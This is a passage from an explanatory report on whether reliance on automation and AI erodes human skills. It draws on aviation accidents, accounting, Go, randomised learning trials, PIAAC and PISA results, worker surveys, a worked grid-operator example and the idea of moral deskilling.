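None of these studies tested the same pilots earlier in their careers, so Casner's pilots may always have found it harder to track their position than to hold a course. In research from the 1970s, however, pilots who stopped flying for some months kept most of their control of the aircraft but lost much of their ability to carry out procedures from memory and keep track of where they were. This makes it more likely that Casner's pilots had got worse. Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots what they were thinking about during the flight. Those whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse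 at the mental tasks. The pilots who kept their minds on the flight may therefore have been getting some practice.

If this pattern holds outside the cockpit, office workers such as lawyers and accountants are vulnerable to deskilling. Their work doesn't rely on hand skills, and AI would mostly take over the kind of reasoning that faded fastest in pilots.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The conclusions in the 2012 final report by the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, are more cautious than the common claim that the accident proves automation has made pilots forget how to fly.

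Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected because the readings no longer agreed. The captain was resting, and one of the two co-pilots took the controls and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed until it stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The speed readings were valid again after about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall and kept the nose high for most of the fall. The aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

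The BEA's list of causes includes the co-pilot's inappropriate control inputs and the crew's failure to connect the loss of speed readings with the right procedure. It found that a gap in training lay behind these errors, as neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude or handling unreliable speed readings there. This is never-skilling, a term also used for doctors and machinists, and the BEA didn't list the decay of a skill the two men once had as a cause. The agency also criticised the equipment. The cockpit didn't clearly show that the speed readings disagreed, and the stall warning stopped when the measured speed became very low, then started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

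The investigators also looked at more than a dozen earlier flights on which similar Airbuses had lost their speed readings. None of those crews lost control, although their aircraft were just as automated. So automation doesn't leave most pilots helpless when speed readings fail, but it had kept the co-pilots of Flight 447 from ever having to fly by hand at that altitude. Regulators have since required airlines to train pilots in manual handling and stall recovery.

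### Accountants without their software

Pilots have to take regular tests in a simulator, but most office workers never have to show that they could do their job without their software. Their employer may not find out that they can't until the software is unavailable.

The information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his colleagues studied an accounting firm whose accountants had used a program for more than a decade to manage clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, whose value they have to write down each year. The program was ordinary software, not AI. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) recounts that when the firm stopped using it, the accountants found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Rinta-Kahila's team described the case in 2018 and again in a longer 2023 paper, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*.

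In the 2023 account, complacency and loss of skill reinforce each other. The program gives correct results, so accountants stop following how it reaches them. They get less practice and check the output less carefully. As they understand less, they become less able to spot an error or do the calculation another way, so they have to rely on the program more. Managers contribute too, because they see correct accounts every month and have no reason to test the staff or pay for training. As a result, neither they nor the accountants notice the loss of skill.

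The team based this account on interviews, mostly about events years earlier. It had no earlier test of the accountants' skills, and one firm can't show how common the problem is. Staff also come and go over ten years, so some of what looks like forgetting may be people who joined later and never learned the work. Still, this is one of the few cases in which an employer removed the automation after so long. The 2018 paper also describes how the staff recovered the work, which was easier because accounting rules are written down and many accountants elsewhere still apply them.

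### Go players who got better

In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Within a few years anyone could download a program stronger than any human. If strong machines always made people less skilled, the standard of professional play should have fallen.

Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a Go program to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chance of winning, compared with the move the program would have chosen. The quality of play had changed little for decades, then rose after Go programs overtook people. Players also tried new moves more often, and these were better than earlier new moves.

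Part of this may be memory. Players can memorise the openings a program plays most often, and those moves will score well in a study that uses a program to judge play. But in most games the players soon reach a position that nobody has memorised and have to work out their own moves.

Go players differ from the doctors and accountants mainly in when they use the machine. They choose their moves in games where AI is forbidden and review them with the program afterwards. The program shows them what would have been better, but they have to find the next good move alone. The Polish doctors saw the AI's marks on the screen while they were still looking, and on days without AI nobody told them what they had missed. A hospital could copy the Go players by having doctors examine a recording alone before switching on the AI's marks.

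Go professionals' reasons for practising are harder to copy. Audiences and sponsors pay to see people play Go, though a program would play it better, so a professional who can't play without the machine has no career. Accountants have no paying audience for working out depreciation by hand, so they lack this reason to practise it.

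## Experiments on learning and practising with AI

Go professionals choose their moves alone and consult the program afterwards, but students and trainees often use AI while they are still working on a problem. Experiments can show whether this changes what they learn, because researchers randomly assign who gets the AI. The studies of Polish doctors and airline pilots had no random assignment. The most important result is how well people do on a test without AI.

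### Mathematics practice in Turkey

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran the best-known trial in schools. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practised with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4. Others had a tutor version, which used material from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. A control group practised without AI. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* gives the results compared with that group:

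| | Practice problems | Test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% more correct | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% more correct | No difference |

The 17% fall is relative, and equals about five marks out of 100. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) convert it to 0.19 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely pupils' scores vary. A fall of that size would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd.

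The tutor version avoided the harm but did not improve learning, although people sometimes cite it as a success. Its users got more than twice as many practice problems right as pupils who practised alone, but knew no more than them afterwards.

### Engineers and an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) report a trial for the AI company Anthropic with 52 adults who could already program in Python. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

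People who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who hadn't, according to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations, enough to move an average engineer down to about the 23rd percentile. AI users weren't significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But all the AI users finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

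The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they had worked.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find or check their errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
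| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked how it worked | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The seven people who asked only about concepts learned about as much as those without AI, and took only two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything. But these groups are tiny, and the engineers chose how to work. Those who asked how the code worked may have been keener to learn, so the table can't show that a delegator would have scored 65% if told to ask questions.

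The engineers had little reason to learn, since the researchers paid everyone a flat $150 and told them to work as fast as possible. Some workplaces create similar incentives, but an engineer who expects to maintain the same code next month has more reason to understand it. Anthropic sells coding assistants, so it had little to gain from the result, although the assistant in the trial ran on a rival's model, OpenAI's GPT-4o.

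### Solving less and giving up sooner

A trial with 52 people is too small to measure an effect precisely. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In each, half the participants worked through a series of problems with an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip a problem, and nobody lost money for a wrong answer.

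| Task | People analysed | Solved without AI (AI group / control) | Skipped (AI group / control) | Gap in solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | 0.45 SD |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | 0.20 SD |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | 0.42 SD |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people in the AI group who were bad at fractions could pass by copying from the AI. As a result, the control group lost 43 of its 163 members, while the AI group lost only 6 of 191. In the second experiment, the researchers screened everyone with a test before the AI appeared. The gap fell by more than half, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

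These results probably don't show skill decay, because adults don't forget how to subtract fractions in fifteen minutes. Liu and colleagues think that instant answers make unaided work feel harder by comparison, and that people who never struggle through a problem don't find out what they can do. There are also more ordinary possible explanations. The control group had warmed up by solving eleven problems by hand, and some AI users may have been annoyed at losing their assistant. The test came immediately afterwards, so the effect might not have lasted until the next day.

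In the second experiment, 61% of the AI users said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers. This group solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. The groups had done about equally well on the pretest, which makes this comparison better than the one between the engineers, but participants still chose how to use the AI.

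### When AI helped people learn

Contractor and Reyes found the opposite with ordinary ChatGPT. They gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to read about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. About half were allowed to use AI. On a test taken without AI straight afterwards, they scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the control group's 56.3%, a gain of 0.28 standard deviations. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though that gap could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

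Some students cheated on the first test, and more of them were in the AI group. Excluding those who admitted cheating reduces the gain on that test to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody appears to have cheated a week later.

Differences in the set-up may explain part of the contrast with the engineers. The students earned lottery tickets for correct answers on the tests, and most used the full 35 minutes whether or not they had AI. They spent more of that time reading and less writing. At home, many would probably have finished early.

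Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 earlier trials, including the Turkish one, that compared students who had studied with AI and students who had not, on a test taken without it. On average, the students who had used AI scored modestly higher, by 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). The pool excluded trials on working adults, such as Anthropic's.

Some of the encouraging results come from tutors built for teaching. In a Harvard physics course, a tutor with instructions full of course content produced larger immediate gains than active-learning classes, according to *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) and *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (2026). Active learning is itself a good way to teach, so this is a demanding comparison. In Sierra Leone, 48 mathematics classrooms took part in a trial of Guided Learning, a teaching mode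 of Google's Gemini. Classes that used it in half their weekly lessons for eight weeks gained 0.26 standard deviations, though the team running the trial was evaluating its own company's product.

These tutors differ from a plain chatbot mainly in giving hints or questions instead of solutions, so the student still has to work out the answer. They also often rely on material that teachers have chosen. In a trial with 95 undergraduates reviewing engineering material, those who followed a structured series of prompts beat the control group by 0.86 standard deviations, while those who used the same AI however they liked beat it by only 0.09.

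However, designing AI tools to support learning doesn't always work. At the Technical University of Munich, a specially built programming tutor and plain ChatGPT both raised students' scores on an exercise, but a later test showed that neither group had learned more than students without AI. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered students towards using the same tool to learn rather than to get answers, and four of them raised later test scores.

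### Who fixes the mistake

Performance with AI is a poor guide to learning. In one trial, 69 children aged 10 to 17 learned Python over ten sessions. Those with an AI code generator did far better during training, by 1.67 standard deviations, but did no better or worse than the others on a later test without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a similar trial with 117 people, in which ChatGPT improved their essays but made no detectable difference to how much they learned.

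Practice normally produces both a piece of work and a more skilled person. Someone who writes a program by hand makes a mistake, sees the program fail, guesses the cause and tries again. In Anthropic's trial, people without AI ran into more errors, and the largest gap in quiz scores was on questions about finding errors. Running into errors seems to help only when people work out the corrections themselves. The engineers who repeatedly asked the assistant to troubleshoot had the lowest scores of all and took the longest.

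That conclusion still rests partly on comparisons between people who chose how much help to take. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked, but the people who asked may have been slower to begin with.

Two studies that often come up in this debate are weaker evidence. In one, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain regions, and many of its members couldn't quote from the essay they had just written. But people who do less of the writing should show less of the brain activity that goes with it, and that doesn't mean their brains have become less able.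 Only 18 people came back for the session in which the groups switched tools, the part of the study that could have shown a lasting effect.

In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed people at a German institute three times over six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Daily use of AI rose from 52% to 96%. The reported fall in accuracy from 95% to 48% is the difference between the easiest problem and the hardest, not a decline over time. The study had no control group, and some of the participants changed from one survey to the next.

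### Doctors and lawyers in training

Medical educators worry most about never-skilling, and the trials so far haven't found it. In China, 187 dental students spent a week learning operative skills from videos, and those who also had ChatGPT did 0.67 standard deviations better when they performed the skills in virtual reality without ChatGPT. In another Chinese trial, medical students who reviewed orthopaedics with ChatGPT for a week scored 0.40 standard deviations higher on an exam. A third trial, with 77 interns, found no difference, but nearly everyone scored close to full marks.

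All of these trials used ChatGPT as a study aid. None followed junior doctors in hospitals where AI writes the notes and suggests the diagnosis on every shift, the setting where never-skilling would be most likely.

A trainee can also learn the wrong thing. In an experiment cited by Tsim and colleagues, medical students who saw misleading AI explanations made less accurate diagnoses than students who saw no explanation, and their confidence no longer matched how often they were right. Beginners are bad at judging their own performance even without AI. In an earlier study of 157 first-year medical students working with virtual patients, at least 95% overestimated how well they had done.

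Few studies compare how AI affects junior and senior professionals. Contractor and Reyes cite one from 2026 by Autor and colleagues, in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Experienced lawyers may be able to see why an AI's draft is better than their own, which juniors may not yet know how to do. If other professions are similar, AI could improve today's experts while doing little to train new ones.

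### What schools and training programmes have tried

Having students start alone and bring in AI later didn't help in a trial by researchers in Berlin, in which 334 university students studied economics from a textbook. Those who had an AI tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those with only the textbook. Those who had to read alone for ten minutes before using the tutor scored 0.13 higher than the textbook-only group, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial doesn't rule out delay as a remedy, because ten minutes of reading is very different from attempting a problem and getting it wrong.

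In an experiment at the University of Nottingham, students who received brief written guidance on using ChatGPT to learn pasted fewer questions into it, but their exam scores didn't rise.

Exams without AI can show who has learned. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where people practise competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, but this pattern didn't appear among users who had also qualified for elite contests that ban AI. The authors' explanation is that qualifying selects people who use AI to support their practice rather than replace it. The contests may also give people a reason to practise that way, but the data can't show this because nobody assigned users to enter them.

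Simulators let trainees practise rare emergencies and let examiners watch them work without help. Tsim and colleagues report that they improved novices' reasoning with a tool that made them judge their own confidence during simulated medical cases. The tool addresses overconfidence, but the study didn't test whether simulator sessions can replace the practice trainees lose when AI takes over work.

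Nobody appears to have tested giving juniors the tasks they need to learn from even when AI could do them, though this is the proposal that would change work the most. Tsim and colleagues suggest sorting tasks by what each learner can already do. AI would do some tasks and assist with others, and the trainee and a human teacher would do the rest. The plan is sensible, but it requires beginners to judge their own ability, which most of those 157 medical students couldn't do. A supervisor could judge for them, but this would take up the supervisor's time. A hospital could test the idea by having half its trainees write down a diagnosis before they see the AI's, then assessing all the trainees without AI a year later.

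Many of these remedies depend on good teachers, who may also be delegating work to AI. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers behind the Turkish trial, has since run an experiment with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils. FutureEd quotes him as saying that teachers let AI produce homework and lesson plans with very little input of their own. *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, the draft paper on the experiment, hasn't yet gone through peer review.

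### Who would study for years

A course can make learning possible, but students also need a reason to do it. Contractor and Reyes model a student who has to hand in an essay. In simplified notation, a student who writes it without AI learns

K = A·v + B·g.

Here v is how much the student values knowing the subject, including what the knowledge will earn later, and g is how much they want a good grade. A and B depend on how much each hour of work teaches them. If the student has AI write the essay, the grade no longer depends on what they know, so the second term disappears:

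K = C·v.

C is at least as large as A, because AI can also explain the subject to anyone who asks.

Suppose A and B are both 2, C is 3, and the student cares equally about knowledge and grades (v = g = 1). They learn 4 units by writing the essay and 3 by delegating it, which is a modest loss. Then suppose the skill loses most of its value in the job market and v falls to 0.2. A student who writes the essay still learns 2.4 units, because they want the grade, while one who delegates it learns only 0.6. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much of what people learned at school may have depended on having no other way to get the grade. In the model, students who value knowledge less are also more likely to delegate.

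A supervised exam without AI restores that link, because students again need to know the subject to get the grade. This is probably the strongest argument for such exams. But an exam can only motivate people who have enrolled. Someone deciding whether to spend ten years becoming a radiologist will also consider what radiologists will earn by then, and a harder exam makes the training less attractive. Employers also have less reason to pay for training once AI does the work that used to cover its cost, as in the apprenticeship models discussed earlier.

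Enthusiasts alone couldn't staff every hospital at night, so a government might have to pay people to learn a skill that the market no longer rewards. None of these trials varied how much people could later earn from a skill, so they can't show how much the government would have to pay.

### From an hour to a career

Most of these trials lasted between an hour and a few weeks, and most of the participants were beginners in what they were learning. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference between shorter and longer interventions. That is mildly reassuring, but even a long intervention at a university lasts only about as long as a course, while deep expertise takes years of increasingly difficult cases. A small loss in each lesson could add up over those years, or it could disappear once trainees start doing the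 work themselves.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers the longest period of these studies, but without random assignment. It used records from a commercial mathematics platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared, comparing problems that were easier and harder to hand to AI, and also supervised and unsupervised work. It concluded that AI had reduced both study time and learning. The records are closer to ordinary life than a laboratory session, but something else about unsupervised work may have changed in those years and affected the results.

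Most of the trials used chatbots that answer questions, while newer coding agents can write, run and correct a whole program after a single instruction. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from these agents, because writing a question for a chatbot at least makes them think about the problem.

A trial long enough to settle the matter would need trainees who go without AI for years. In an early pilot of Anthropic's trial, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, about 25% still did, despite a stricter warning and sessions that lasted only about an hour.

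## Population tests, surveys and how loss could be measured

Governments have tested large samples of their people for decades, far longer than any of these trials lasted. If reliance on AI were already making whole populations less able, the test results might show it.

### Adults who read less well

The largest test of adults is the Survey of Adult Skills, or PIAAC, run by the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries. People aged 16 to 65 work through everyday reading and number problems. About 160,000 people in 31 countries took part in the second round, according to the OECD's *Adult skills in literacy and numeracy declining or stagnating* (2024). Twenty-seven of those countries had also taken part in the first round, most of them 11 years earlier. The OECD's *How adults' proficiency in key information-processing skills has changed* compares the two rounds on a scale from 0 to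 500.

| | Countries that rose | No clear change | Countries that fell | Largest rise | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literacy | 2 | 14 | 11 | Finland, 15 points | Poland, 31 points |
| Numeracy | 8 | 12 | 7 | Finland and Singapore, 17 points | Lithuania, 22 points |

*Comparison to PIAAC Cycle 1*, a release by Ireland's statistics office, reports that US scores fell by 12 points in literacy and 7 in numeracy. Most of the decline in literacy was among people who already read poorly. In numeracy, 11 countries had more adults at the two highest levels than before, with no increase at the lowest. This is mildly reassuring about a society's competence, because the people who run complicated systems mostly come from the highest scorers.

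Many countries also had more older people and more immigrants by the second round, and both groups tend to score lower. The OECD's adjustment for these changes made little difference in most countries, but it reduced Austria's fall in literacy from 11.9 points to 5.6, a fall small enough to be due to chance. About a quarter of people took the first test on paper, while everyone took the second on a tablet. However, a trial beforehand suggested that the results were comparable.

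Poland's large fall should be interpreted with particular caution, because Polish adults left 14.2% of the literacy questions unanswered, up from 5.6%, while the share they got wrong hardly changed. Some of them may have been less patient with the test rather than less skilled, much as the Polish endoscopists may have been making less effort.

Researchers can also use the survey to look for signs of skill decay, by comparing people born in the same years at two different ages. In most countries, young adults seem to gain skill as they reach their thirties. In six, including Korea and Hungary, people aged 27 to 34 in 2023 did worse than their generation had done in the first round. That looks more like decay than never-skilling, since the generation had once done better. But the survey tested different people each time, so it can't show that any individual got worse.

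### Pupils who rush

PISA, another OECD test, measures how well 15-year-olds can use their knowledge of reading, mathematics and science. The 2025 round covered more than 760,000 pupils in 91 countries and economies, according to The Indian Express' *Math and reading scores fall to record lows*. The average for OECD countries was the lowest so far in all three subjects. Over ten years it had fallen by 28 points in reading, 22 in mathematics and 7 in science. In *The State of Global Education, according to PISA*, Andreas Schleicher, who directs the OECD's work on education, equates 20 points with roughly a year of learning. He accepts that the data don't explain the decline.

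The PISA scores rule out some simple explanations for the fall in reading. Sweden kept its schools open in the spring of 2020, but its reading scores fell by about 21 points between 2022 and 2025. Costa Rica closed its schools for around 20 weeks and saw no significant change. Poverty doesn't explain the fall either. Over the same three years, reading scores fell by 20 points among well-off pupils and by only 4 among disadvantaged pupils, according to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*.

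The same chapter describes pupils who seem less willing to concentrate. Success rates fell fastest on questions about long texts. The share of pupils who rushed through a simple opening exercise and got it wrong rose from almost 7% in 2018 to 11% in 2025. In most countries, pupils said they had put less effort into the test. In a separate survey, teachers said they spent 16% of class time keeping order in 2024, up from 13% in 2018. Pupils also read less for pleasure, miss more school and spend more time on social media. Any of these could have lowered scores, and most of them probably affect one another.

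If pupils care less about a test that doesn't count towards their grades, their scores exaggerate the loss of skill. But a habit of giving up on long texts would also be a problem for anyone who later has to use a 400-page manual to find a fault.

Changes in who takes the test also complicate the comparison. In Cambodia, Paraguay and other countries, many more 15-year-olds are now in school. The newcomers tend to be poorer and score lower, so the average can fall even if teaching hasn't got worse. In the United States, too few schools gave complete responses, and Chalkbeat's *PISA results 2025 show US gaining as other countries decline* (2026) reports that the OECD couldn't rule out bias in either direction.

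### IQ scores that stopped rising

IQ scores rose in many countries for most of the twentieth century, then began to fall in several of them. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018) studied this reversal in Norway, using the tests that young men take before military service. Average scores rose by about three points between men born in 1962 and men born around 1975, then fell by about the same amount for men born around 1990.

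Bratsberg and Rogeberg compared brothers born in different years and found the whole rise and fall in scores within families. Two popular explanations, immigration and less able parents having more children, can't account for this, because they would change which families the young men came from but wouldn't make brothers differ. The cause must therefore be something that changed over time for children of the same parents, such as schooling, reading habits or the media they grew up with. The study can't identify which, and it can't show whether the men could do less or the questions just suited them less well.

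Elizabeth Dworak and colleagues (2023) studied the scores of about 394,000 American adults who took an online test between 2006 and 2018. Scores fell for reasoning with words, numbers and patterns, but rose for mentally rotating shapes. People chose to take the test, so the kind of person taking it may have changed over the years.

### Could AI be the cause?

Generative AI can't explain these declines. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but the youngest men in the Norwegian study had taken their test by about 2010, and the American data end in 2018. Adults took the second PIAAC test in 2022 and 2023, when hardly anyone had used a chatbot for long.

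Only PISA 2025 came late enough to show an effect of AI. Reading scores had been falling since about 2012, so AI didn't start that decline either, but it could have made it worse. The table splits the ten-year change in the OECD average at 2022, the last round before ChatGPT. The figures for the period before 2022 are the ten-year change minus the change since 2022.

| | 2015 to 2022 | 2022 to 2025 |
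|---|---|---|
| Reading | −14 points (2.0 a year) | −14 points (4.7 a year) |
| Mathematics | −13 points (1.9 a year) | −9 points (3.0 a year) |
| Science | −7 points (1.0 a year) | no change |

Reading scores fell more than twice as fast after 2022 as before, as one would expect if AI were doing harm. The decline in mathematics only appears to have sped up. Scores held steady until 2018, then lost nearly all of the 13 points over the next four years, a little over 3 points a year, and the pace has hardly changed since. Science scores stopped falling, although pupils can ask a chatbot for help in all three subjects. AI might harm reading in particular, for example if pupils have it summarise long texts instead of reading them. But short videos could have the same effect, and these averages can't distinguish between the two effects.

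By 2025, 46% of pupils in OECD countries were using AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn, according to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*. The Indian Express reports that those who had been taught to check AI's answers tended to score higher than frequent users who hadn't, though this may be because good schools are more likely to teach checking. A better test of AI's effect would be whether scores fell most in the countries where pupils took up AI fastest, after allowing for how fast scores were already falling there.

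### What workers say

In 2026 IBM's research institute surveyed 8,800 employees and 1,500 senior personnel managers around the world. The trade website People Matters reports that 60% of the employees were concerned that AI was weakening their skills, and that three-quarters of those, or about 45% of all the employees, said it had already begun. They most often named critical thinking as the ability they were losing. Among the managers, 46% called skills erosion a major concern.

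IBM sells AI systems, so it has little reason to frighten customers away. But it also sells advice on how to introduce AI, so it can benefit from reporting problems that good planning can fix. The survey found, for instance, that organisations that clearly divide tasks between people and AI report 18% less risk and 20% better quality, by their own estimates.

Health workers are even more worried. Lenharo cites a survey of American health-care workers, published in June 2026, in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians feared losing skills by relying too much on AI.

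Such figures are a good measure of worry, which matters in itself because worried nurses may support rules that keep their skills in practice. But they measure skill poorly, because people can lose an ability without noticing, as the accountants did, or overrate themselves, as the medical students did with virtual patients. People can also wrongly blame AI for rustiness that comes from age or a change of job.

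People who worry about losing a skill could be less likely to lose it. Suppose one nurse worries about her arithmetic and so works out a dose by hand every week, while a colleague doesn't worry and hasn't done so for three years. A survey that asked about worry would count only the first nurse as a problem. Asking both when they last calculated a dose without the software would be more useful, because they would be reporting an event rather than judging their own ability.

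### Too few specialists to show up

Even a perfect test of the general population would be of little use for judging whether a country could run its power grid by hand. Suppose a country has 40 million working-age adults and 4,000 of them know how to operate the grid. PIAAC tests roughly 5,000 people per country. Random samples of that size would contain an average of 0.5 grid operators, and most would contain none. All 4,000 operators could forget their work without measurably changing the national average.

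A falling average can also mislead, because literacy could decline for twenty years while a few thousand well-trained operators stayed as good as ever. General ability matters mainly for recruitment, since a utility needs applicants who can follow a difficult manual and do the mathematics. In PISA, the share of top performers in mathematics fell by about two percentage points between 2015 and 2025, while the share in science didn't change. A fall of that size might make recruiting harder, but it would hardly leave a country with no one to train.

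### Testing the people who would have to do it

To find out whether a society could still run a particular system, someone would have to test its practitioners with the automation switched off, on the work they would face if the automation failed. Those who did badly could practise for a week and take the test again, which would help separate people who are only rusty from people who never learned the work.

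Test scores would mean little without the number and ages of the people who pass. Twenty excellent operators are a weak reserve if fifteen of them are about to retire. Records of when each person last did the job by hand would give an earlier warning than test scores, because practice stops before skill fades. A full assessment would also compare how long the whole team needs to restore service with how long people can manage without it.

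An invented example shows how these measures fit together. A regional grid company uses software to balance supply and demand and to guide the restart after a blackout. Without the software, each shift needs eight controllers, and a long failure would require four crews, or 32 people. The company assesses its controllers twice, five years apart.

| Invented figures | Year 1 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|
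| Licensed controllers | 40 | 42 |
| Passed a simulator test without the software | 36 | 24 |
| Of those who passed, aged 58 or over | 6 | 14 |
| Typical time since last working by hand | 8 months | 5 years |
| Time to restore power in a simulated blackout | 9 hours | 20 hours |

The company can now fill only three crews instead of four, but a staffing report would show a small improvement because there are two more controllers than before. If the batteries in the region's telephone masts last 12 hours, the controllers would lose contact with the power stations before they finished the slower restart.

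Suppose eight of the 18 controllers who failed in year 6 pass after a week's practice. With a week's warning, the company would have exactly the 32 it needs. The other ten controllers have never worked without the software.

Over the next seven years the 14 older controllers retire, leaving 18 who can do the job. If the company can train four people a year, replacing those 14 takes three and a half years. It should start before the halfway point, even though starting then would apparently leave enough time, because the people best able to teach the work are probably the ones who are leaving.

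Grid controllers might prepare for the test rather than for a real failure, and their company might choose easy faults to avoid an embarrassing result. A regulator could reduce both problems by setting the faults itself and changing them each time. It would also have to keep some results secret, because a list of grids that can't restart by hand would help an attacker.

### Hardly anyone is looking

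For general skills, PIAAC and PISA do part of the tracking that Critch and Krueger called for, but AI researchers have shown little interest in deskilling. For *Brainrot* (2026), Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none on the subject. In 2025 only 10 of about 18,000 papers dealt with threats to people's thinking or mental health, although more than 2,000 were about AI safety. They also searched the documents that seven AI developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had published about their models, which covered hate speech, cyberattacks and factual errors far more than deskilling.

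The search was rough. For deskilling it used only the terms "offload", "deskill" and "skill degradation", so it could have missed papers that described the problem in other words. Much of the relevant research also appears outside these conferences, as the colonoscopy studies did in medical journals, and Anthropic published its trial with programmers in 2026, after the period searched. Even if the search missed nine out of ten papers on deskilling, though, the subject would be a tiny part of the conferences' work.

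Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons, which they admit are based largely on their own impressions. Laws already cover some other harms, and companies have little to gain from encouraging people to use their products less. Deskilling is also harder to detect. A researcher can find hate speech by reading a chatbot's reply, but a lost skill would show up months later, in a person who is no longer using the chatbot.

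Only an employer or a regulator can switch off a control room's software and test the staff, so AI conferences may be the wrong place to expect such measurements. Developers could still help by publishing which tasks people in each profession most often hand to their AI systems. A regulator could then test those tasks first.

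## Moral and civic judgment delegated to AI

A regulator can test grid controllers because everyone agrees what a working grid looks like, but testing whether an official still judges people fairly would be much harder. In *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013), the philosopher Shannon Vallor argued that the ability to judge fairly can also fade if machines make the decisions. Green's *Artificial intelligence decision making and moral deskilling* defines moral deskilling as losing skill at moral decisions for lack of experience and practice. This definition covers both people who once judged well and people who never had to learn.

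### Learning to judge by judging

Vallor starts from Aristotle's view that people acquire virtues much as they acquire skills, by habit and practice. A child learning honesty begins by telling the truth under the guidance of someone honest, and gradually learns whom to tell, when and how much. This know-how isn't enough to make someone virtuous, because people can know what is right and not do it, but a well-meaning person without it will keep getting things wrong. In most theories of expertise, people gain such know-how by making decisions repeatedly, seeing how they turn out and hearing corrections from those who already judge well, which they no longer do when a machine decides for them.

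In 2015 Vallor extended the argument from weapons to social media and care robots, and argued that they could also build moral skill. She treats each technology's effect as an empirical question.

She thinks the loss would be bad even if machines decided better than people, much as people regret the loss of handicraft when factories make good chairs. Not everyone will share that value judgment. Her other reason matters more for a society's competence. Someone with the authority to overrule a machine needs experience of making similar decisions, and nobody will have that experience if people stop making them.

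Moral skill is harder to test than technical skill. A water utility can measure the chlorine in its water, but two experienced judges can disagree about an offender's sentence without either being incompetent. A low score on a test of moral judgment might show only that the person disagreed with whoever wrote the answers.

People whose moral judgment has declined may not notice, because they would need good judgment to see that theirs had got worse. The accountants who lost their software discovered that they couldn't finish the job, but an official who no longer notices that a decision is cruel can still make it, and will probably think it was fine.

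An agency could partly test officials' judgment by giving them the same case twice, months apart and with the names changed, or by putting an important fact deep in a file and seeing who finds it. These tests would catch carelessness, but an official could pass both and still be too harsh.

### A benefits officer and her screen

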